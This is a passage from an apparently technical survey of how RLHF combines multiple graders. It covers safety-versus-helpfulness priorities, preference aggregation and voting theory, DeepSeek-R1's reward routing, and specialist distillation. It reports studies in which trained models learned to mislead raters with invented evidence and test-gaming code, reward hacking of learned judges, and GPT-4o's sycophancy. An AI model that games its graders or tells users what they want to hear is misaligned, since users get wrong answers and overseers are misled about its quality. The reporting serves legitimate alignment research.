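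They also argue that no single number can rank responses if any gain in safety, however small, must outweigh any gain in helpfulness, and safety can take any value from 0 to 1. At each level of safety, the most helpful response must earn more than the least helpful one, which leaves a gap between their rewards. The gaps for different levels can't overlap, because every response at a higher level must earn more than every response at a lower one. Each gap therefore contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so there aren't enough fractions for every level to have its own.

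Real graders often use only a few levels, and then the problem disappears for individual responses. If safety runs from 0 to 3 and helpfulness from 1 to 4, a reward of four times safety plus helpfulness is always higher for the safer response. The problem returns with averages, which are what reinforcement learning maximizes. A policy that always scores 3 for safety and 1 for helpfulness has an average reward of 13. A policy that always scores 4 for helpfulness, but scores 2 instead of 3 for safety a tenth of the time, has an average reward of 15.6, so training favors the less safe policy.

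Vamplew and colleagues also have practical reasons for keeping the scores separate. Developers can change their priorities without starting again, and can see which trade-off led to a bad decision. They also think maximizing a single reward is dangerous. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for collecting round pebbles and invents technology or builds a corporation to get more of them. Vamplew and colleagues compare this to the thought experiment of a superintelligent AI that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. This danger is a reason not to build such an agent, but it doesn't refute Silver and colleagues' hypothesis, which is about whether the agent would be intelligent.

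### Putting safety strictly first

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms for strict priority. "Lexicographic" refers to the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. In one version, training first finds the best achievable average for safety, $k_1$. It then maximizes helpfulness, $K_2$, without letting safety, $K_1$, fall more than a small tolerance $\tau$ below that level:

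$$\text{maximize } K_2(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad K_1(\theta) \ge k_1 - \tau$$

As in Safe RLHF, a multiplier rises while the policy breaks the condition. But a developer using Safe RLHF has to choose the limit in advance, while here the limit comes from the level of safety that training reaches.

This avoids choosing a limit that is too lax or impossible to meet, but it sacrifices a lot of helpfulness. With no tolerance, the flat refusal about keyless cars wins because its safety score is 1.0 and the outline's is 0.9. The refusal would still win if the outline scored 0.99 and the difference were only grader noise. A tolerance of 0.1 lets the outline win, but choosing that tolerance is much the same decision as choosing a weight.

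Skalse and colleagues prove that one family of their algorithms finds the right policy if, among other conditions, the agent keeps trying every action in every situation and the tolerance is smaller than any difference between the values of two actions. They acknowledge that people generally can't know that difference beforehand. A language model also can't try every response to every prompt. The algorithms don't guarantee safe behaviour during training.

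The version with multipliers helps settle part of the dispute. At each update, it combines the objectives in a weighted sum, and it adjusts the weights according to how the whole policy has been performing, which the score of a single response can't show. Each update therefore needs only one number, but the training system has to keep the separate scores to calculate it.

### How much the two aims conflict

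The two graders have little to disagree about on most prompts. Meta kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples in Llama 2's training data while increasing the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. Safety scores rose, and the average helpfulness score stayed the same. Meta's own reward models produced both scores.

In 2026, Fang and colleagues also improved both helpfulness and safety with their gradient method, ORPG, this time giving neither priority. A 4B model trained with ORPG averaged 5.59 for usefulness and 6.90 for harmlessness, compared with 5.11 and 6.41 when trained with GRPO on the summed rewards. More of the improvement came from balancing the two gradients when they already agreed than from resolving conflicts between them. The scores seem to come from the same reward and cost models that guided the training, so the gains may partly come from the model learning to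 score well with those graders.

These averages can hide the prompts where helpfulness and safety really conflict, such as the question about keyless cars. Recent work on such prompts often tries to improve the safe response instead of finding a better weight. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the model's existing boundary between answering and refusing but makes the refusals more informative. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes. In principle, a developer could then use different balances for a medical service and a children's tutor without training the model twice.

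## Human raters who disagree with each other and with the facts

The crowdworkers whose rankings trained Safe RLHF agreed on only about two-thirds of the pairs they compared. Raters sometimes disagree because they want different things, and sometimes because some of them are mistaken. Training usually treats both cases alike, because a reward model pools all the comparisons into one score per response and the policy learns to raise that score.

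### How pooling picks a winner

Most reward models pool comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each response a score $r$ and assumes that a rater prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

The model predicts an even split between two responses with equal scores, and predicts that 73% of raters will choose a response that scores 1 point higher than the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as likely as possible. The model doesn't account for who the rater is, so it treats a dissenting minority as random noise around a shared opinion.

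Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that when raters really differ, a reward model's scores rank responses by their Borda count, provided every pair gets unlimited comparisons and the model can give any response any score. The Borda count is an 18th-century voting rule in which each voter gives a response one point for every response they rank below it. The scores follow this ranking because, at the best fit, a response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, so the response that wins more often overall must have the higher score.

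Suppose 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Points from the 55% | Points from the 45% | Average points | Bradley-Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.45 | 1.52 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0 |

In one example, a majority of raters prefers option A to each of its rivals, but the reward model gives option B the highest score. The model predicts that 63% of raters would choose B over A, when only 45% would. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that reward models inherit from the Borda count, a voting rule.

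Choosing B is defensible, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of raters rank A last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes Borda as favouring broad acceptability over the support of a narrow majority. Critics of Borda object that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

C's effect on the result is harder to defend. Every rater prefers B to C, so C should not win, but without it A would beat B by 55 to 45. Near-duplicates can also distort the result. A language model often samples many paraphrases of one answer, and Halpern and colleagues explain that the number of paraphrases can change the scores. One remedy is to give less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but someone must then decide how to measure closeness.

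Cleaning the data can also change the winner. Many developers reduce each pair to its majority label before training, which replaces Borda with a rule that counts how many rivals a response beats, and A wins under that rule. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 55% falsely report the ranking A, C, B, the Borda averages become 1.10 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.90 for B.

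Reinforcement learning then magnifies small differences in reward. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the response's reward and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. If the original model wrote A and B equally often, the new one writes B 1.7 times as often as A when $\beta$ is 1, and about 200 times as often when $\beta$ is 10.

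Comparisons between responses don't record how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers satisfaction by 1 unit for each of the 80% of users who don't need it and raises it by 10 for each of the other 20%. Including it raises average satisfaction by 1.2 units, but responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

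### Other ways to settle a difference of wishes

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents a training method that protects the worst-off group of raters. The method starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices. It then refits each reward model to the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Training then repeatedly updates the policy to raise the expected reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

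They first measured how well a single reward model predicts a minority's choices, using GPT-4 to simulate raters from two groups. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices 70.4% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, this fell to 42.0%, worse than chance, while accuracy for the majority was 71.6%.

The policy trained with two reward models gave better answers than the original model 57.5% of the time for one group and 60.0% for the other. A policy trained on a single reward from the ten-to-one data won 55.1% of the time for the majority and 45.1% for the minority. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because the two reward models apparently learned from evenly split raters. With a single reward trained on an even split, the win rates were 56.0% and 52.0%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, on only 50 prompts.

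If the points in the A, B, C example measure satisfaction, always writing B gives the 55% group 1 point and the 45% group 2. Writing A a third of the time and B otherwise gives both groups 1.33, the highest score the worse-off group can get. But the rule ignores group size, so 1% of users with unusual tastes would have as much influence as the other 99%. Like the minimum rule for panels of reward models, it also needs a common scale, so someone has to decide how one group's points compare with another's.

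Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, do without scores. They train a preference model that reads two responses and predicts how many people would prefer each. The policy then looks for a way of responding that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In the running example, this policy always writes A, which beats every rival, and 45% of people get their last choice every time. The method helps more when majority preferences form a cycle. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Borda picks C, and two other well-known voting rules pick A and B respectively. Nash learning would write A 27% of the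 time, B 64% and C 9%, and no other policy would beat that mixture on average.

A mixture also changes gradually as the population changes. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of nearly equal size whose preferences form such a circle. A tiny shift in the population switches a reward-trained policy from always giving one answer to always giving another, but changes the Nash mixture only slightly. Halpern and colleagues show that if each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model, Nash learning's worst-case loss of average satisfaction is as small as any method can guarantee from one comparison per rater, while the Borda winner can lose about twice as much or more. The drawback of a mixture is that two people who ask the same question may get different answers.

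*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a classification system that makes the choice of raters explicit. The system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new example. The developer allocates jury seats to people with chosen characteristics, and the system draws many juries that fit this allocation. It averages the predicted labels within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

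With twelve jurors who award points as in the table, A wins if the 45% group has three seats or fewer, B wins if it has five or more, and four seats give a tie. A developer can therefore give a small group real influence over the questions that affect it most. The developer can also pick a jury that will produce the verdict it wants, so the method makes the choice of jury visible but doesn't ensure that it is fair.

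Steering the model separately for each user would give A to the 55% and B to the 45%, so everyone would get their first choice. Methods for doing this usually learn a few shared dimensions of taste and estimate each user's position from a handful of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. It also can't settle questions where one answer has to serve everyone. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of a US government system that affects all citizens. An answer can also harm someone other than the user, as with a question about breaking into keyless cars.

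### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. As Conitzer and colleagues set it out, the rule has to satisfy these conditions:

- It accepts any combination of individual rankings and returns a complete, consistent ranking.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
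- The collective order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B, not on where they place C.

Arrow showed that the only rules that satisfy all of these are dictatorships, in which one person's preferences always prevail.

Fair aggregation is still possible under the theorem. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule for rankings has to relax the last condition, which leaves many rules to choose from. Borda relaxes it, which is why C could determine whether A or B ranked higher. The theorem does not apply to per-user steering, because it produces no collective ranking. It also does not apply to methods that measure how strongly people feel on a scale comparable between them, because Arrow's rules use only the order of each person's preferences.

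Reward models can also break the unanimity condition, though not because of Arrow's theorem. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its features, with the weights learned in training. It proves that Bradley-Terry training can make such a model rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first and the data is complete.

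Their counterexample is easier to follow if we call the two features detail and warmth. Suppose a 60% majority of raters values both equally and wants more of each, while the other 40% want less detail and don't care about warmth. The raters compare responses with (detail, warmth) values of (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the two groups rank them in opposite orders. The reward model that best fits these comparisons gives detail a weight of 0.27 and warmth a weight of 0. Now consider a response with 0.01 less detail and 0.02 more warmth than the (0, 0) response. The majority prefers the new response because the added warmth outweighs the lost detail, and the minority prefers it because it is less detailed, but the reward model scores it lower.

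The proof puts near-copies of all three responses into the training data, so raters do compare this pair, but the fitted weights hardly change because the same two weights must account for every comparison and the large differences dominate. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) shows that the failure can't occur with just three responses unless their features lie on a straight line. The example is a simplification because real reward models also learn their features, though Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the result to richer models. Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that always respects unanimity, so this failure is avoidable, unlike Arrow's result.

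### Raters who accept wrong answers

Voting theory treats each rater's ranking as what that person wants. If the raters are wrong about a fact, a fair count of their votes reproduces the mistake.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human approval makes such mistakes more common. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Both tasks have known right answers, so the researchers could grade the raters as well as the model.

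The researchers used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on rewards that approximated human approval. For the reading task, they tried a general reward model, trained on public votes on chatbot responses, and a specific one, trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that raters mostly relied on a few simple tests.

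The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
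|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. Before training, a model arguing for a wrong answer often contradicted itself. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read but passed the tests that raters wrote. One program passed all the raters' tests but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt, which was more readable, had passed 58.3%. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, accuracy rose and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often.

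A later review of the code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models in the reading task were not given the passage, so they could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded. It also found that the policy's copy of the passage was cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from it. The policy could hardly learn to answer correctly, so the way to earn more reward was to be more persuasive.

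The reviewers gave the full passage to both the policy and the general reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept Llama 3.1 but again hid the passage from the reward model and truncated it for the policy, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human raters or test the specific reward model. They also found milder truncation in the programming task, where it affected about a third of the prompts.

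The original researchers told the reviewers that they limited the information deliberately, because real raters often can't check a long source either. That is true of some rating work, but the restriction narrows the finding. The review doesn't dispute the measurements showing that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. However, the experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary training on human approval would have this effect when both the policy and the grader can see the evidence.

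Other experiments suggest that raters can be misled even when no text is missing. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80%. In a test where the model advised shoppers, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. In *RLHS* (2025), 200 people shopped with an AI assistant, rated it, then rated it again after learning what they had bought. An assistant trained on immediate ratings averaged 3.74 at first, slightly better than one trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account, but satisfaction with it then fell sharply. Thumbs-up ratings from users have the same weakness, because people usually give them before they find out whether the advice was good.

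### Telling a different wish from a mistake

Developers can't tell what caused a low rating from the rating alone, so they have to collect more information. They can show the raters the source text or give them more time, and see whether their ratings converge. The reference answers for the reading task came from three to five people working without a time limit. If raters still disagree when they have the same evidence and time to read it, they probably want different things.

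Developers can also ask the same rater the same question twice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings express no settled view, particularly on questions about values. Removing the most inconsistent raters from two datasets of human feedback reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The removed raters' inconsistency leaned in one direction, so it did not cancel out in the average as random inconsistency mostly would.

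Conitzer and colleagues ask whether correcting for irrational answers might discard real information or become an excuse to remove inconvenient feedback. A developer who filters out raters should at least check whether the removed raters come mostly from one group, and whether they are just as inconsistent on questions with known answers.

When a fact can be checked, the result should override the raters' judgment, however many raters there are. Adding raters helps only if each is right more often than wrong. In the reading task with the specific reward model, one rater accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after. If five raters judged each wrong answer independently, a majority would accept about 33% before training and about 77% after, so voting would reduce errors before training but increase them afterward.

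Many responses need both treatments. Whether a chatbot states the income rules for a Pell Grant correctly is a matter of fact, but whether it should mention the grant to every student is a matter of judgment. A developer can use a checker to withhold reward from responses with factual errors, then rank the rest by raters' preferences. This makes sense only if the checker is reliable. For example, a checker that rejects 45° because the reference answer is π/4 shouldn't overrule the raters.

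For the part that depends on what people want, the developer should keep the split between raters instead of reducing it to a majority label. But Halpern and colleagues point out that a 50–50 split may come from a population that doesn't care or from two camps that care a great deal. With one comparison per rater, the developer can't tell which. Two comparisons from each rater can reveal the groups, under certain assumptions, but only if the dataset records who made each choice.

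Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect conflict between raters when nobody had recorded its source. They used a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, and removed the labels showing which criterion each rater had used. They then tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25.1% of jailbreaks. Their alternative model predicts a range of scores for each response, and the range is wide where raters conflict. Using the bottom of that range as the reward cut the figure to 13.4%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful response on harmless prompts fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

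Using the low end of the range of raters' scores works well for safety questions, where a strong objection should count for more than enthusiasm about helpfulness. For a poem or a political question, the same rule would mark down any answer that a minority disliked, and the model would learn to write inoffensive answers.

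## DeepSeek-R1 and the practice of giving each grader its own prompts

Many developers avoid most conflicts between graders by routing, which means sending each kind of prompt to a different grader. If maths problems go to an answer checker and requests for poems go to a reward model, the two graders never score the same response, so they can't disagree about it.

The best-documented example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the model's rewards, and the supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), gives more detail.

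### How DeepSeek divided the work

DeepSeek first trained a simpler model, R1-Zero, using only problems that a program could grade. The reward was the sum of two equally weighted rule-based scores, one for a right answer and one for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. GRPO training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses per question. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

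R1-Zero often mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek built R1 in four stages to fix this:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards, plus a new reward for keeping to one language.
3. It fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them reasoning. Some of the reasoning problems were unsuitable for rules, so the model DeepSeek-V3 compared the answers with references. DeepSeek kept only the right ones, so this learned judge filtered data and never set a reward.
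4. It ran another 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning, this time with general prompts as well as reasoning problems.

DeepSeek writes the reward in the last stage as a sum:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{general}} + R_{\text{language}}$$

In practice, only one of the first two terms applies to any prompt. Rules grade responses to reasoning problems. Each general prompt comes from a helpfulness or safety dataset, and that dataset's reward model scores the response. The helpfulness model evaluates only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety model evaluates the reasoning too.

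The prompts divide neatly between graders partly because DeepSeek chose prompts to suit its graders. All 22,000 of its science questions were multiple-choice, and it left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

R1 was much better than R1-Zero at general tasks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's responses with a reference model's, R1's win rate was 87.6% and R1-Zero's was 24.7%. R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 71.5% against 75.8%, but the two models differed in too many ways to attribute the lower score to any one grader.

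### The language reward

The language reward is the share of words in the model's reasoning that are in the target language. DeepSeek added it to the reward for both reasoning and general prompts, so it shared prompts with the other graders. In a test on a 7B model, language consistency gradually deteriorated without this reward and stayed stable with it. Maths scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted this loss because the reward makes the output more readable for people.

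Adding rewards together was less risky for DeepSeek than for Yuan and colleagues, whose summed rewards led their model to write short wrong answers. Among correctly formatted responses, a right answer earns 1 for accuracy and the language reward is at most 1, so a right answer never scores below a wrong one. Keeping to one language also leaves the model free to reason at length.

The language reward can still dominate an update. Suppose all four responses to a problem are right, three are entirely in the target language, and the fourth is 90% in it. GRPO gives the first three an advantage of +0.58 each and the fourth −1.73, the same penalty a single wrong answer would get alongside three right ones. This may explain some of the loss in coding, but DeepSeek didn't test it.

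### Why the preference rewards came last

DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. At 32 questions per step, 400 steps cover at most 12,800 prompts, less than a fifth of the 66,000 general prompts DeepSeek had collected.

In the first version of the report, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes, DeepSeek wrote that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking". The Nature supplement charts an example in which the helpfulness model's score rose over about 700 steps while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming competitions, fell.

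The chart shows that the training did harm, but not exactly how. The policy may have learned to exploit the helpfulness model, or it may have lost some programming skill because the reward no longer depended on that skill. A held-out measure of helpfulness would help to distinguish these explanations. In either case, a short final stage limits the damage. R1's own coding did not suffer over the last stage, when its score on the hard LiveCodeBench problems rose from 33.16% to 34.44%.

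The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives a different reason for the order, arguing that preference rewards were feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. The two reasons are compatible, since this one concerns when to start using a reward model and the other concerns when to stop.

Other developers make the reward stricter during training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes agents that plan trips under many constraints. For the first two epochs (passes through the data), the agents earned partial credit from a sum of sub-scores. They received a coarser score for the next two epochs and a reward only for complete success in the last. Partial credit gives a weak agent something to learn from, and removing it later stops the agent from learning to produce incomplete plans.

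### Why DeepSeek set step graders aside

DeepSeek also tried step graders early in the project and gave three reasons for abandoning them. A single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Finally, DeepSeek wrote that a learned step grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes computing power and complicates the process.

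The experiments with padded solutions and "Thank you" answers support the third reason. But "inevitably" is too strong, because a small share of known answers prevented the problem in Cheng and colleagues' policy. DeepSeek itself found step graders useful for ranking finished responses, and noted that its failures don't prove the approach can't work.

### What other developers have published

Later systems have kept much of this division but rely more on learned judges. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) combines verifiable rewards with rubric scores that the model gives its own outputs. The earlier Kimi k1.5 used answer checkers, learned quality scores and a reward term for length.

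*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes one of the more detailed systems, in which rules grade logic, code and instruction following, while learned judges check answers in science and maths. In a test over 450 training steps, these judges gave results 2.0% better on average than the math_verify library. This fits the earlier evidence that rule-based checkers reject many correct answers.

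For prompts without a checkable answer, StepFun's judge compares each response with a fixed reference response and estimates how likely it is to beat the reference. The judge lowers this estimate for long responses instead of scoring length separately. Within this category of prompt, a response gets zero if it contains fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language, whatever the judge's estimate, so a persuasive style can't make up for an invented source.

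In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek stopped using reward models that output a number. Rules and test suites still grade tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, the policy itself judges responses using rubrics, and DeepSeek trains the policy's judging and writing together. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores with few human labels. Rentschler and Roberts found that a policy acting as its own judge learned to reward empty assurances, but their judge had no rubric and no training as a judge.

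Some developers let different kinds of graders score the same response. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a model carries out tasks on a live database. It earns credit from programs that check the final state of the database and from a language model that makes further checks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) mixes rubric and rule-based rewards to train a model that simulates software environments.

| System | Graders | How they combine | Reason given |
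|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Rules, two reward models, language score | One main grader per prompt, plus the language score | Reward models invite hacking |
| Kimi K2 | Verifiable rewards, the policy as judge | Both in one training framework | To cover open-ended tasks |
| Step 3.5 Flash | Rules, learned answer checkers, a comparing judge | By type of prompt, with zero for certain faults | Tasks differ in what can be verified |
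| DeepSeek-V4 | Rules and tests, the policy as judge | By type of prompt, in separate specialists | Fewer human labels, no losses from mixed training |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Rules, rubrics | Hybrid reward | More faithful simulation |
| K2-Horizon, tool use | Database checks, a language model | Both score the same response | A graded reward instead of pass or fail |

### A separate specialist for each kind of task

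Routing keeps graders from scoring the same response, but their scores are still used to train the same model. Several developers now train a separate specialist model for each kind of task, with its own prompts and rewards, and then train one final model to imitate them all. For V4, DeepSeek used this method, with more than ten specialists, in place of the mixed-task reinforcement learning stage in its earlier models. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes five specialists, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve. Third-party notes on *Kimi K3* list nine, divided by domain and by how long the model should reason.

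The final step is on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes a response, and the specialist for that kind of prompt calculates the probability it would have given each token. In the simplest version, the training signal for a token is

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{specialist}}(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{student}}(\text{token})}$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the specialist gives it 0.6, the signal is +1.10 and the token becomes more likely. If the student gives it 0.5 and the specialist 0.05, the signal is −2.30. Comparing the probabilities of just one token is noisy, so DeepSeek compares those of every possible token instead. No grader scores the student at this stage, so graders can't conflict.

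Specialists can also separate conflicting goals within one kind of task. V4 has three reasoning modes, and DeepSeek trained specialists for them with different length penalties, so one reward didn't have to suit both a quick reply and a long proof.

DeepSeek said it aimed to avoid the losses that often come from training on mixed rewards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, tested whether such losses occur. They trained specialists in maths, science, coding, instruction following and tool use, then compared three ways of producing a single model: pooling all the prompts in one training run, distilling the specialists, and merging the specialists by adding their parameter changes to the original model. IFBench measures instruction following, and the averages cover eight benchmarks.

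| Training | AIME 2026, 8B | IFBench, 8B | Average, 8B | Average, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 25.9 | 42.0 | 57.0 |
| Separate specialists | 39.9 | 42.8 | 53.8 | 63.9 |
| Pooled prompts | 47.2 | 37.9 | 54.6 | 62.3 |
| Distilled specialists | 41.0 | 42.8 | 53.2 | 63.3 |
| Merged specialists | 43.3 | 37.0 | 53.7 | 63.7 |

Pooling gave the best average of the three on the 8B model and the worst on the 4B model, so mixed training isn't always harmful. Maths, science and coding helped one another. Training on maths alone raised the science score by about 5 points, nearly as much as training on science did. Instruction following got little help from the other domains, and pooling lost much of the specialist's gain. Distillation kept most or all of that gain, but its average stayed below the specialists' on both models. It also requires more training overall, because the specialists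 have to be trained first.

Wu and colleagues also found that training a model to follow instructions could make it worse at using tools. The two graders never scored the same response, but they still conflicted because training on their scores changed the same model parameters.

### Prompt shares act as weights

A developer who adds scores has to choose a weight for each grader. With routing, the share of prompts does the same job. If a fraction $p_k$ of the prompts go to grader $k$, training tries to raise

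$$J = \sum_k p_k\,\mathbb{E}[r_k]$$

where $\mathbb{E}[r_k]$ is the average reward on that grader's prompts. Doubling a grader's share of the prompts roughly doubles its influence. Wu and colleagues saw this directly. Where one domain got no help from the others, pooled training progressed in proportion to the number of prompts from that domain. They had given instruction following 19% of the prompts and tool use 12%.

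With GRPO, a grader's influence on training can differ from its share of the prompts, because a group of answers with equal rewards teaches the model nothing. Suppose half the prompts are maths problems graded by an answer checker, and the other half go to a reward model. If the answers are all right or all wrong in 60% of the maths groups, the maths groups that contribute to the update make up only 20% of all groups. The reward model's scores almost never tie, so nearly all of its 50% contribute, and it grades about 71% of the groups that affect the update. This share grows as the policy masters the maths problems, even if the split of prompts stays the same.

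The number of responses per prompt also affects each task type's share of the responses. StepFun samples 256 reasoning prompts with 16 responses each, 512 preference prompts with 8 each, and 128 tool-use prompts with 8 each. Preference tasks therefore make up 57% of the prompts but 44% of the responses, the same share of responses as reasoning tasks.

Training specialists only postpones this choice. DeepSeek's distillation formula gives each specialist a weight, which typically depends on its "relative importance", and someone still has to decide how important each one is.

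### Prompts that belong to two categories

Routing works best when each prompt clearly calls for one grader, unlike the question about how thieves break into keyless cars. If DeepSeek had put that question in R1's safety dataset, a flat refusal and a useful outline of how to protect the car might have earned about the same reward, because the safety model learned only to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. In the helpfulness dataset, working instructions for breaking in would probably have earned the most, because no safety score would have counted against them. R1's published reward has nothing like Meta's switch for Llama 2, which replaced the helpfulness score with the safety score when the safety score was very low.

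A request to write a program and explain it to a beginner raises a similar problem. A test suite can grade the program, but using it alone gives the model no reward for a good explanation. A learned judge could grade the explanation but might miss a bug.

A developer can route parts of the grading instead of whole prompts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), from Huawei, sends each criterion in a rubric to either a fixed program or a learned judge. For the beginner's program, the test suite would check whether the code works, and the judge would assess whether the explanation is clear. The developer then has to combine the verdicts, which routing whole prompts avoids. Huawei's rule for combining them gives essential criteria priority over additional ones.

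### How much developers disclose

The share of prompts each grader receives acts as its weight, so a list of graders isn't enough to show what a model's training favoured. Even developers that release their models' parameters often don't report these shares. The *Solar Open 2* report, for example, treats the data mix for its first two stages as outside its scope.

DeepSeek published prompt counts, step counts and some of its failures, and it let outside scientists examine R1 before publication in Nature. Science News, in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers*, called this rare for an AI company. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a call for other firms to do the same.

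Developers of closed models disclose much less. OpenAI has described one of the rewards behind GPT-5, which multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, but has not published a full list of the other graders or the share of prompts each one scored. If a closed model starts to flatter its users, outsiders can't tell which grader rewarded the flattery or how much of the training relied on that grader.

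## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Researchers call this sycophancy, a term that also covers telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

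### How a new reward can outvote an old one

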